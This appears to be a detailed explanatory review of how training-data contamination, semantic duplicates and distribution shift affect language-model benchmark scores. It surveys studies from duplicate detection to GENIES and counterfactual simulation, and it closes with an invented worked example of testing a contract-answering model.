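Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts posed the same task. When the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Because it missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted, the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

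That is less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because mistakes add up over many candidates. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of non-duplicates and its errors are independent. The probability that it accepts at least one of 100 non-duplicates is then

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63.$$

The judge's errors hardly matter for MBPP, because it accepted about 40% of the candidates, far more than such errors could explain. Duplicates of CodeForces problems are rarer, so the 76% figure depends heavily on how well the second check removed the judge's mistakes. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind, too few to measure an error rate of 1%.

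The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 10% and 19% are ordinary paraphrases. Students normally get credit for recognising a familiar algorithm behind an unfamiliar problem, so a high duplicate rate under this definition doesn't mean that a model has simply looked up the answers.

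### Why the usual filters miss duplicates

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, mostly by looking for shared n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The published values of $n$ range from 10 to 20. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
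|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.1% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.57% |

These rates may be somewhat higher in unfiltered text, because Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned their data and probably removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch. But no filter that compares strings could match the binary string problem with the exercise about sums, and a looser filter would delete a lot of harmless text.

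### Does training on duplicates raise scores?

Finding a duplicate in the training data doesn't prove that it helped the model. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore split each of three benchmarks (MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR) in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. In MuSR's long murder mysteries, the model must work out which of two suspects is the murderer. A program generates each mystery from a tree of facts, so the researchers could make semantic duplicates by writing a new story around the same tree, or by changing facts that don't affect the solution.

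The table gives accuracy in per cent. In cells with two figures, the first is for the half with duplicates and the second is for the other half.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Best kind of semantic duplicate | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Most similar training texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

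On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it had learned something about this kind of mystery and not just the answers to particular ones. Part of the gain came from the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for these experiments. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, accuracy rose to only 81–83%.

On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy to 28%. The result is hard to interpret because the original model had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

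Similar texts that were not duplicates produced no clear gain on any benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic doesn't explain the improvement. That conclusion is weaker than it looks for MuSR, because even the most similar texts in the corpus were quite different from its mysteries, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.4. The comparison is fairer for MBPP, where the corpus contains many similar exercises, but the gain from semantic duplicates was also much smaller there.

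They call generalisation shallow when gains reach other items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Testing whether the gains stop there requires a good control benchmark, and they acknowledge that theirs were weak. For MuSR they used another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before and after fine-tuning, close to the 24% expected from guessing. For ZebraLogic they used science questions. For MBPP the gains did reach a related benchmark, as semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The evidence that duplicates help with other items in the same benchmark is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help with nothing else.

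### A more realistic dose

Those experiments fine-tuned a model on little except duplicates. To estimate a natural rate, Spiesberger and colleagues noted that about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP problem:

$$0.4\times0.001=0.0004,$$

or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then made a training set of 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 murder mysteries. After ten passes through the data, they tested the models on the other 125 mysteries:

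| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and on these unseen mysteries they were not significantly worse than exact copies. The result for Olmo is the least secure, because part of the gap comes from a fall in its accuracy when trained without duplicates. That accuracy fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten, about the level of guessing between two suspects.

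The dose is realistic for MBPP, whose simple programming exercises are common on the web. It may not be realistic for MuSR, since the search found no natural duplicates of its mysteries. For MuSR, the experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries were as common in the training data as simple programming exercises.

Researchers also disagree about whether gains on unduplicated items distort a score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat such gains as part of generalisation and do not correct for them, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues say that they confound the benchmark. Both positions make sense for different uses of the score, because the gain reflects a real improvement at solving mysteries of this kind but overstates the model's ability to reason in general.

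### Familiarity is a matter of degree

How often something occurs in training also matters, not just whether an item has a duplicate there. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and co-workers studied number problems with a few worked examples in the prompt. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), they found that a model's accuracy was strongly correlated with how often the terms in the problem had appeared in its pretraining data. A model that had simply learned the rules of arithmetic would not show this pattern.

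Newer work finds similar effects for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in a training corpus with how likely a model was to recall them correctly. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the probability of correct recall and the logarithm of the frequency was 0.93, so going from 10 occurrences to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

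*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how models represent relations such as the one between a country and its currency. When a model has learned such a relation well, a simple linear formula can often convert its representation of the country into that of the currency. How well this worked correlated more strongly with how often the two terms occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the first term (0.66) or the second (0.59). In the terms used for compositional benchmarks, the frequency of the compound mattered more than the frequencies of its atoms. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer joint occurrences for the formula to work well than one with 1 billion. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that the same amount of exposure can be enough for one model and not for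 another.

Frequency doesn't explain every error. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read the values of numbers from a model's input embeddings with nearly perfect accuracy. The remaining imprecision in the embeddings explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings reduced these errors. Some embeddings may be less precise partly because the numbers are rare, but the imprecision is the immediate cause of these errors.

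Familiarity and accuracy can also be correlated because easy problems tend to be common. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. A model might therefore do better on problems with duplicates even if it had learned nothing from them.

A cipher avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose we encode a message by moving each letter three places along the alphabet, so that "the cat sat" becomes "wkh fdw vdw". We decode it by moving each letter back, and we would follow the same procedure if the original were "sat the cat". Thomas McCoy and co-workers used this kind of task to test GPT-4. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. Someone who applies the rule letter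 by letter should do equally well on both, though a person might also use likely words to correct a slip. GPT-4 is an old model, and we can't infer from its scores how large the effect is in current ones.

### Changing a familiar task

Another way to test whether a model has learned a rule or only familiar examples is to alter the task. For example, 15 + 16 is 31 in base ten but 32 in base nine. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that earlier language models did worse on altered versions of familiar tasks. In the more recent test on altered MATH problems, GPT-4.1 was less accurate than predicted, which fits this finding.

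A lower score on an altered task doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original. Most people also find addition harder in base nine, even though they understand addition. The comparison needs an estimate of how difficult the altered version would be for a learner who had practised both equally.

Rewording raises the opposite problem, because a model may still benefit from earlier exposure. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this with tasks that each present a database query or a short Python program with a missing value and offer four options. Only a private record that Singh invented specifies the right option, so a model that has never seen the record can only guess, whatever its general ability.

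Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model on different halves of the records and compared their accuracy on the same tasks. Copies that had not been trained on the relevant record were about 25% accurate, as expected. Fine-tuning on the record raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the structure of the database or the program's interface but kept the underlying problem the same.

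We can't infer much about ordinary contamination from the size of these gains, because the training data repeated each record 32 times and Singh chose how strongly the fine-tuning affected the model. But rewording a benchmark clearly doesn't make it new to a model trained on the original.

### Evidence of novelty without the training data

People who can't search a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether the data included an item. Membership inference tests do this, for example by checking whether the model gives a text an unusually high probability. Wei and colleagues evaluated several such tests on models with 8 billion parameters, using benchmark items that occurred a known number of times in the training data. The AUROC was 52–56% for items that occurred once, which is close to guessing. It was 66–79% for items with 16 copies and 97–100% for those with 64 or 256.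 A negative result is therefore weak evidence that an item is new. The tests are also designed to detect particular texts, so they are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates.

Developers can do better because they control the training data. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers add some test items to it a known number of times and use them to calibrate a membership test. Simple tests needed no more than ten such items. Developers could then give less weight to items that the model has probably memorised. But if those items are harder than the others, this makes the test easier and the score is still too high, so developers also have to estimate how the model would have done on the memorised items without having seen them.

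A simpler method is to use material that did not exist when training ended. LiveCodeBench, for instance, keeps adding recent programming problems. If we know when every training stage ended, we can be sure that the training data contains no copies of problems written after that. But we can't tell from a problem's date whether it is of a familiar kind. Most of the CodeForces duplicates shared only an algorithm with the test problem, so new competitions will presumably also include problems that call for algorithms already in the training data.

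The First Proof project uses mathematical problems that its contributors have solved in their own research without publishing the solutions. This guarantees that each problem has a solution and that the solution is not on the web. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that in the project's second round, four AI systems together produced acceptable proofs for seven of the ten problems.

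### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to exclude a memorised answer is to use a problem that nobody has solved. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), the research institute Epoch AI presented a benchmark of 68 such problems, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty.

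A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings.

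A model that fails on this benchmark may still have found a proof, but run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematics. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines because the proof relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

A model that solves an open problem has produced an answer that nobody was known to have found before, but it may have used existing methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known technique. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known methods. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the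 one about distances, which had been the subject of many papers.

The models also had access to an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, so a successful proof might combine methods learned in training with others the model had just looked up. When Epoch AI announced the results, mathematicians had not yet examined what was new in the five solutions.

Whether these problems are out-of-distribution again depends on which problems count as equivalent. If problems are equivalent only when they require the same result, all 68 were new to the models. If they are equivalent when the same method solves them, we can't classify a problem until we know a solution, and even then experts might disagree about whether the method is new. The same difficulty arises with proofs by people, who also build on techniques they have read about. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results of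 this kind an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. This claim is about the importance of the results and doesn't depend on how new the methods are.

### Do models retrieve or generalise?

Some researchers, including the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, describe language models as approximate retrievers. On one version of this view, which Spiesberger and colleagues mention, some of a model's outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by their similarity to the input. We can write a simple form of this idea as

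$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and outputs in the training data, represented as vectors, and $k$ measures similarity. The formula is an illustration, and nobody claims that a language model literally computes it. It does show that the view makes no definite predictions until someone specifies $k$.

If $k$ measures only similarity of wording, the view can't explain much of the evidence. Rewritten mysteries helped Olmo 3 as much as exact copies, and they also helped with mysteries that had no duplicate. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found further evidence by comparing several models, over the course of pretraining, with a simple predictor. The predictor finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it. In nearly nine cases out of ten, the run was at most five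 tokens long. The models' probabilities at first became more like the predictor's, but the agreement then levelled off or fell slightly while accuracy on factual questions kept rising. The later improvement must therefore have come from something other than closer imitation of short sequences.

If two problems instead count as similar under $k$ whenever the same algorithm solves them, retrieval can explain far more but is hard to distinguish from generalisation. Recognising that a question about 0s and 1s is a question about sums is much of what we want a model to learn. A retriever that worked on single steps could even produce a new proof by combining familiar steps in an order that no document contains.

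Most plausibly, models learn some procedures that carry over to new material, but apply them less reliably when the material is rare. The view that a model learns general rules and applies them equally well to everything they cover fits the evidence no better than the opposite view. It can't easily explain why GPT-4 decoded probable sentences about four times as often as improbable ones, or why the frequency of a number should affect arithmetic. The loss of reliability on rare material will vary with the model and the task, and most of the direct evidence comes from small or old models.

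Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that none of this matters in practice, because developers can add every common task to the training data rather than rely on the model to generalise. They accept that a model could be very useful even if its generalisation were largely shallow, but reply that we would then have to interpret its scores differently. Adding tasks also requires developers to know in advance what users will ask, and it helps least with the rare requests where we would expect the most errors from frequency effects.

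## How can generalisation be tested without a clear boundary?

We can test how well a model generalises without classifying each test item as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). We only need to state how the test data differ from the training data and measure how accuracy changes with that difference. The hard part is choosing a difference that matters for how people will use the model.

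### Describing the shift

Many papers use the word "generalisation" for quite different experiments. In *A taxonomy and review of generalisation research in NLP* (2023), Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues classified over 700 of these experiments. Their project, GenBench, describes each one along five axes:

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Motivation | practical use; comparison with people; whether the model solves the task in the intended way; fairness |
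| Type of generalisation | to new combinations, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains; robustness to different inputs for the same task |
| Type of shift | in the inputs; in the correct output for a given input; in both; assumed without a check |
| Source of the shift | two natural datasets; one natural dataset with an unnatural split; a mixture of natural and generated data; generated data only |
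| Place in the pipeline | between training and test data; between fine-tuning and test data; between pretraining and later training data; between pretraining and test data; several of these |

GenBench uses "label shift" for a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which other researchers call concept shift.

The axes help to separate experiments that are all called "OOD". Michel's translation test on Reddit comments has a practical motivation and uses natural text from two kinds of source. SCAN's "jump" split tests new combinations of words in generated data. Both change the inputs between training and testing, but a good result on one is little evidence about the other. The last axis matters most for pretrained models, whose pretraining data may already include the words that COGS treats as new.

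The review found that practical motivations were the most common, and studies with this motivation covered every type of generalisation. Several studies claimed to test generalisation but had not checked how their training and test data were related, which is why GenBench has a category for assumed shifts. An earlier version, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), proposes that researchers publish a card with each experiment, marking the experiment's place on the five axes. The card would make studies easier to compare, but it gives the kind of shift, not its size.

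### Why random splits are too optimistic

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared several ways of making a test set with what happens on newly collected data. Their new samples came from sources where users would expect a model to work, such as another news agency, the next day's tweets or the next year's headlines. They then compared the models' performance on these samples with three kinds of split:

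- A random split.
- A split by length, with the longest 10% or so of the sentences in the test set.
- An adversarial split, which makes the test set as different from the training set as possible.

Finding the most different test set exactly would take too much computation, so they picked a sentence at random, put its nearest neighbours in the test set, trained on the rest, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured differences with the Wasserstein distance, the least "moving" needed to turn one distribution into another.

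The tasks have different chance levels, so the results use the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoids:

$$r=\frac{p_s-p_b}{1-p_b},$$

where $p_s$ is the model's score and $p_b$ is the guesser's. Here are five of the seven tasks, with $r$ in per cent:

| Task | Random split | Length split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
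| Detecting two swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Predicting emojis | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| Classifying news headlines | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks, the length split on five and the adversarial split on four. A biased split isn't always harder than a random one. The length split was easier for emojis and headlines, perhaps because a longer text contains more clues.

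Averaged over the seven tasks, the squared error of the estimate was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The swapped-word task accounts for more than half of each average. Its new sample came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly contains books old enough to be out of copyright, so it is debatable whether the sample is the same kind of text as the original book corpus. But the three methods rank in the same order without this task.

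Random splits can also favour the model that does worse on new data. The part-of-speech tagger's final layer chose the labels for a whole sentence together. Removing this layer lowered the tagger's score on random splits from 96.2% to 95.2%, but raised its score on the new sample from 92.7% to 93.0%.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independently collected test sets, or several biased splits of the existing data if new data are unavailable. The second option takes little work and gives a range of results instead of a single figure. But the splits can't include changes that are absent from the original data, so the model may do worse in use than it does on the worst split.

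### Choosing test sets by distance and difficulty

Researchers who use independent test sets must choose which ones. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan and colleagues considered the shifts in earlier benchmarks too easy and built a benchmark called BOSS. It covers five tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic comments, natural language inference, finding names and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one large, varied training dataset and three OOD test sets. For example, the sentiment models train on Amazon reviews, and one of their test sets is DynaSent, a collection of sentences that are difficult for sentiment models to classify.

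*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) required its test sets to have low similarity to the training set, as measured by the sentence encoder SimCSE, and models had to do clearly worse on them.

The second condition makes the benchmark challenging, but if we keep only the datasets on which models do badly, the average score can't show how often a change of dataset causes problems. Some of those datasets may also be hard for every model, including one trained on the same kind of text. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) go further and include a significant fall in performance in one of their definitions of OOD. That definition makes it trivially true that models do worse out of distribution, and Yelp reviews would not be OOD for the film review classifier that was slightly more accurate on them.

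In BOSS, fine-tuned models did better than large language models on ID data, while large models given a few examples in the prompt did better on the OOD sets. Both kinds of model still had difficulty. Robustness methods are meant to close the gap between ID and OOD performance, and results for *SAFT* (2024), a later fine-tuning method, are fairly encouraging. It consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on BOSS's OOD data, and on four of the five tasks it also beat LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model.

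A method can also appear to improve robustness just by making the model better in general. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compares models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. Many models fell on the same trend line, so their SQuAD scores roughly predicted their average scores on the other datasets. A new method that raises both scores along this line improves the model overall, but doesn't make it more robust to the shift than expected from its SQuAD score.

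Benchmarks chosen for their difficulty also go out of date. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) examines 19 fine-tuned models on four kinds of classification task and concludes that 14 common OOD test sets may no longer be a good test of such models. Many others were still difficult, including ANLI and HANS, which were designed to expose weaknesses in natural language inference. A dataset can stop qualifying for a benchmark like BOSS because models have improved, even though it is as far from the training data as before.

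### GENIES

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) often changes the task as well as the text, whereas BOSS changes only the text. Its 69 pairs of source and target datasets serve as analogies for a case that nobody can test directly, in which a model has to judge work too difficult for people to evaluate. If a model trained to judge easy answers can also judge hard ones, that gives some reason to expect that it can judge even harder ones.

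One study trained reward models, which predict which of two responses follows an instruction better, on one dataset and tested them on another. Most pairs of datasets are meant only to be very different, such as Python programming and US history. Other pairs test for a particular mistake, such as preferring answers that flatter the user.

A low score on a target dataset may mean that the model generalises badly or that it lacks the necessary knowledge. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues also tuned the model on data from the target, or on a version of the target without misleading clues. If $S$ is the accuracy after tuning on the source and $T$ the accuracy after tuning on the target, they call $S/T$ elicitation. They also measured the accuracy $Z$ of a simple baseline, which always prefers the response with the lower perplexity, and defined

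$$\text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T}.$$

LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, did well on many of the very different pairs. After tuning on programming problems, it chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with an elicitation of 87%. After tuning on easy visual puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones. Guessing would give 50% on both.

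Results on the other pairs cast doubt on whether the model had learned to judge if a response follows instructions. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, but not to write the response in all capitals, with a note that a response in capitals would earn $100. Tuned models often preferred the response in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones.

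The tuned model agreed with the perplexity baseline on 70% of the target examples, more often than it agreed with the correct answers (66%). Clymer and colleagues tested whether the model had learned from the source data to use low perplexity as a shortcut. If it had, its mistakes should have matched the baseline's more closely when the shortcut worked well on the source data, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that tuning favours features that are common in pretraining data, such as an agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

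Larger models did better on the very different pairs but no better, on average, on the pairs that test for particular mistakes. A benchmark with only the very different pairs would have made the results look much better.

Clymer and colleagues then chose 15 varied pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, and used them to compare training methods. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which looks for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates good responses from bad ones. Its differential elicitation was 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA and a practical maximum of about 48%. LoRA was more accurate when the models were tuned and tested on the same kind of data (94% against 86%), so choosing between the two by ID accuracy would have meant picking the one that generalised worse. Mass Mean Shift was still close to chance, or below it, on six of the 15 pairs.

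However, the comparison is biased against LoRA, because the pairs were chosen based on where ordinary fine-tuning, which used LoRA, had failed. Across all the very different pairs, LoRA and Mass Mean Shift tied at 7%. On the pairs that test for particular mistakes, Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9%, a smaller advantage than on the 15 selected pairs.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues later found that preference training made models less robust, which is consistent with this. But they did not test reward models on the GENIES pairs of datasets, so their finding is not a replication. The GENIES results come from LLaMA models that are old by 2026 standards, and we would have to run the same pairs on current reward models to know whether they make the same mistakes.

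### Training on a fully known corpus

Researchers can be more certain that a change is new to a model if they train the model themselves. For the misspelled TinyStories experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding*, researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on 650 million tokens of the original stories. Each token was a single character, and each typo kept the word the same length. With ordinary tokens, a typo can also change how the word is divided, which would be a second shift.

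They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, with no point at which the stories suddenly became OOD. When every word had a typo, one of the model's later layers had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text.

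The number of features measures how the model responds to the input, not whether it makes more mistakes. To measure accuracy, the researchers added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and gave it to models trained on far larger collections of text:

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

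The web is full of typos, so we can't conclude that these questions were OOD for the models in the way that the misspelled stories were for the small GPT-2. GPT-4o mini's score also fell oddly unevenly, by seven points with the first 5% of typos but only six more when the share rose to 75%. If every typo did similar harm, the first few should have lowered the score much less, so it would be worth checking whether anything else about the altered questions had changed. The fall was somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination, which suggests the models may have partly relied on having seen the original wording.

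The researchers also tried to reduce the effect of a natural kind of noise, the errors in automatic speech transcripts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its internal features on these transcripts resemble those on clean text. Its accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap shrank by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain seems to be a general improvement at the task.

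Using a known corpus is the best way to find out how a particular change affects a particular model, but we can't tell from this how much of the result carries over to a large pretrained model.

### Predicting errors from a model's internal workings

When a model is in use, we often want to know whether a particular answer is correct, however far the input is from the training data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict correctness by checking whether the model was still solving the task in its usual way.

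One of their tasks asks whether an item costs between, say, $5 and $10. A model can solve it by working out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and then combining the two results. Earlier work had found where a model represents such intermediate results. Huang and colleagues used this knowledge in a method called counterfactual simulation:

1. Give the model a new question and record its internal representation of one intermediate result.
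2. Insert this representation into the model while it processes other questions that it normally answers correctly.
3. Check whether its answers change as the two-step procedure predicts. If they do, predict that its answer to the new question is correct.

They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes that lowered its accuracy but shouldn't have affected the correct answer. Here the AUROC measures how well a method separates correct answers from wrong ones. The table compares the new method with the best version of the usual one, which relies on the model's confidence in its output:

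| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | another currency | 96% → 91% | 63% | 86% |
| Working out who receives something | another language | 98% → 83% | 77% | 100% |
| Recalling facts | different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 74% | 93% |
| MMLU | distracting text | 65% → 55% | 77% | 81% |
| Following an instruction | longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 93% | 86% |

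Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings. A second new method, value probing, takes less compute but was usually less accurate than simulation. It trains a simple classifier to read the intermediate result and predicts an error when the classifier's confidence is low.

The advantage was largest when the researchers knew how the model solved the task. MMLU mixes subjects such as law and algebra, whose questions have little in common except that they are multiple-choice. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence was at least as good a guide. Open-ended tasks are likely to have the same problem. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only query. Where it applies, it needs no general measure of distance, because it checks only the features the model uses for the task.

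### A worked test on contracts

Suppose a law firm has fine-tuned a model to answer questions about contracts and wants to know how well the model will handle unfamiliar contracts. The firm and its results are invented.

The firm first defines two questions as equivalent if they require the same set of steps, regardless of names, dates and wording. There are four possible steps: looking up a defined term, applying an exception, counting days and comparing an amount with a limit. Each question requires exactly one non-empty set of these steps, so this is an equivalence relation with $2^4-1=15$ classes. The firm asks two lawyers to sort a sample of questions into these classes independently, because the classes are of little use if the lawyers often disagree.

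Next, it holds out whole classes. The training data contain only the four classes that require a single step, and the held-out classes combine those steps. In one training class, for example, a contract lets either party leave on 30 days' notice, and the model has to say when the contract ends if Tom gives notice on 1 June. In a held-out class, the contract also has an exception that reduces the notice to ten days if a payment is overdue. In another, the model also has to look up what the contract means by "overdue".

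The firm then grades each held-out class by distance, which is the number of its steps missing from the nearest training class. A question that requires all four steps has a distance of 3. This distance ignores the contract's vocabulary, which would strongly affect a measure based on word counts.

Before testing, the firm searches the fine-tuning data for copies and semantic duplicates of the held-out questions, because a few stray two-step questions could make a supposedly new class familiar to the model. It can't search the pretraining data, so it writes its own contracts with invented terms. This rules out copies, but the model may still have met similar questions in pretraining, so the distances measure only how new a question is relative to the fine-tuning data.

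Questions with more steps may simply be harder. The firm therefore trains a comparison model on the same number of questions from all 15 classes, and tests both models on the same new questions:

| Distance | Test questions | Trained on one-step classes | Trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 120 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 60 | 55% | 85% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% | 80% |

The third column, plotted against distance, gives the curve that the firm wanted. The gap between the last two columns estimates how much of the fall comes from missing classes rather than from harder questions. At distance 2, for example, the model's accuracy is 36 points lower than on familiar classes, and about 30 of those points are due to the missing classes. The last row is very uncertain, because with 20 questions a score of 35% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 18% and 57%.

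Over all distances above zero, the first model scores 65%, compared with 91% on familiar classes. The firm concludes that its model generalises badly.

A colleague prefers a different relation, under which two questions are equivalent if they concern the same type of contract. The training data contained only leases and employment contracts, and half of the test questions were about loans and software licences. She sorts the first model's answers again:

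| | Familiar type of contract | New type of contract |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 92% | 90% |
| Several steps | 66% | 64% |

Each cell contains 100 questions. Under her relation, the model scores 79% on familiar classes and 77% on new ones, so she concludes that it generalises well. The model, its training data and its answers are the same in both analyses. A lease question that requires three steps is new under the first relation and familiar under the second.

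Which of these conclusions applies to the firm depends on what its lawyers will ask. If they start working on loans but still ask one-step questions, they should expect about 90% accuracy. If they keep working on leases but ask questions that combine several steps, they should expect about 66%, and less if most of those questions need three or four steps.
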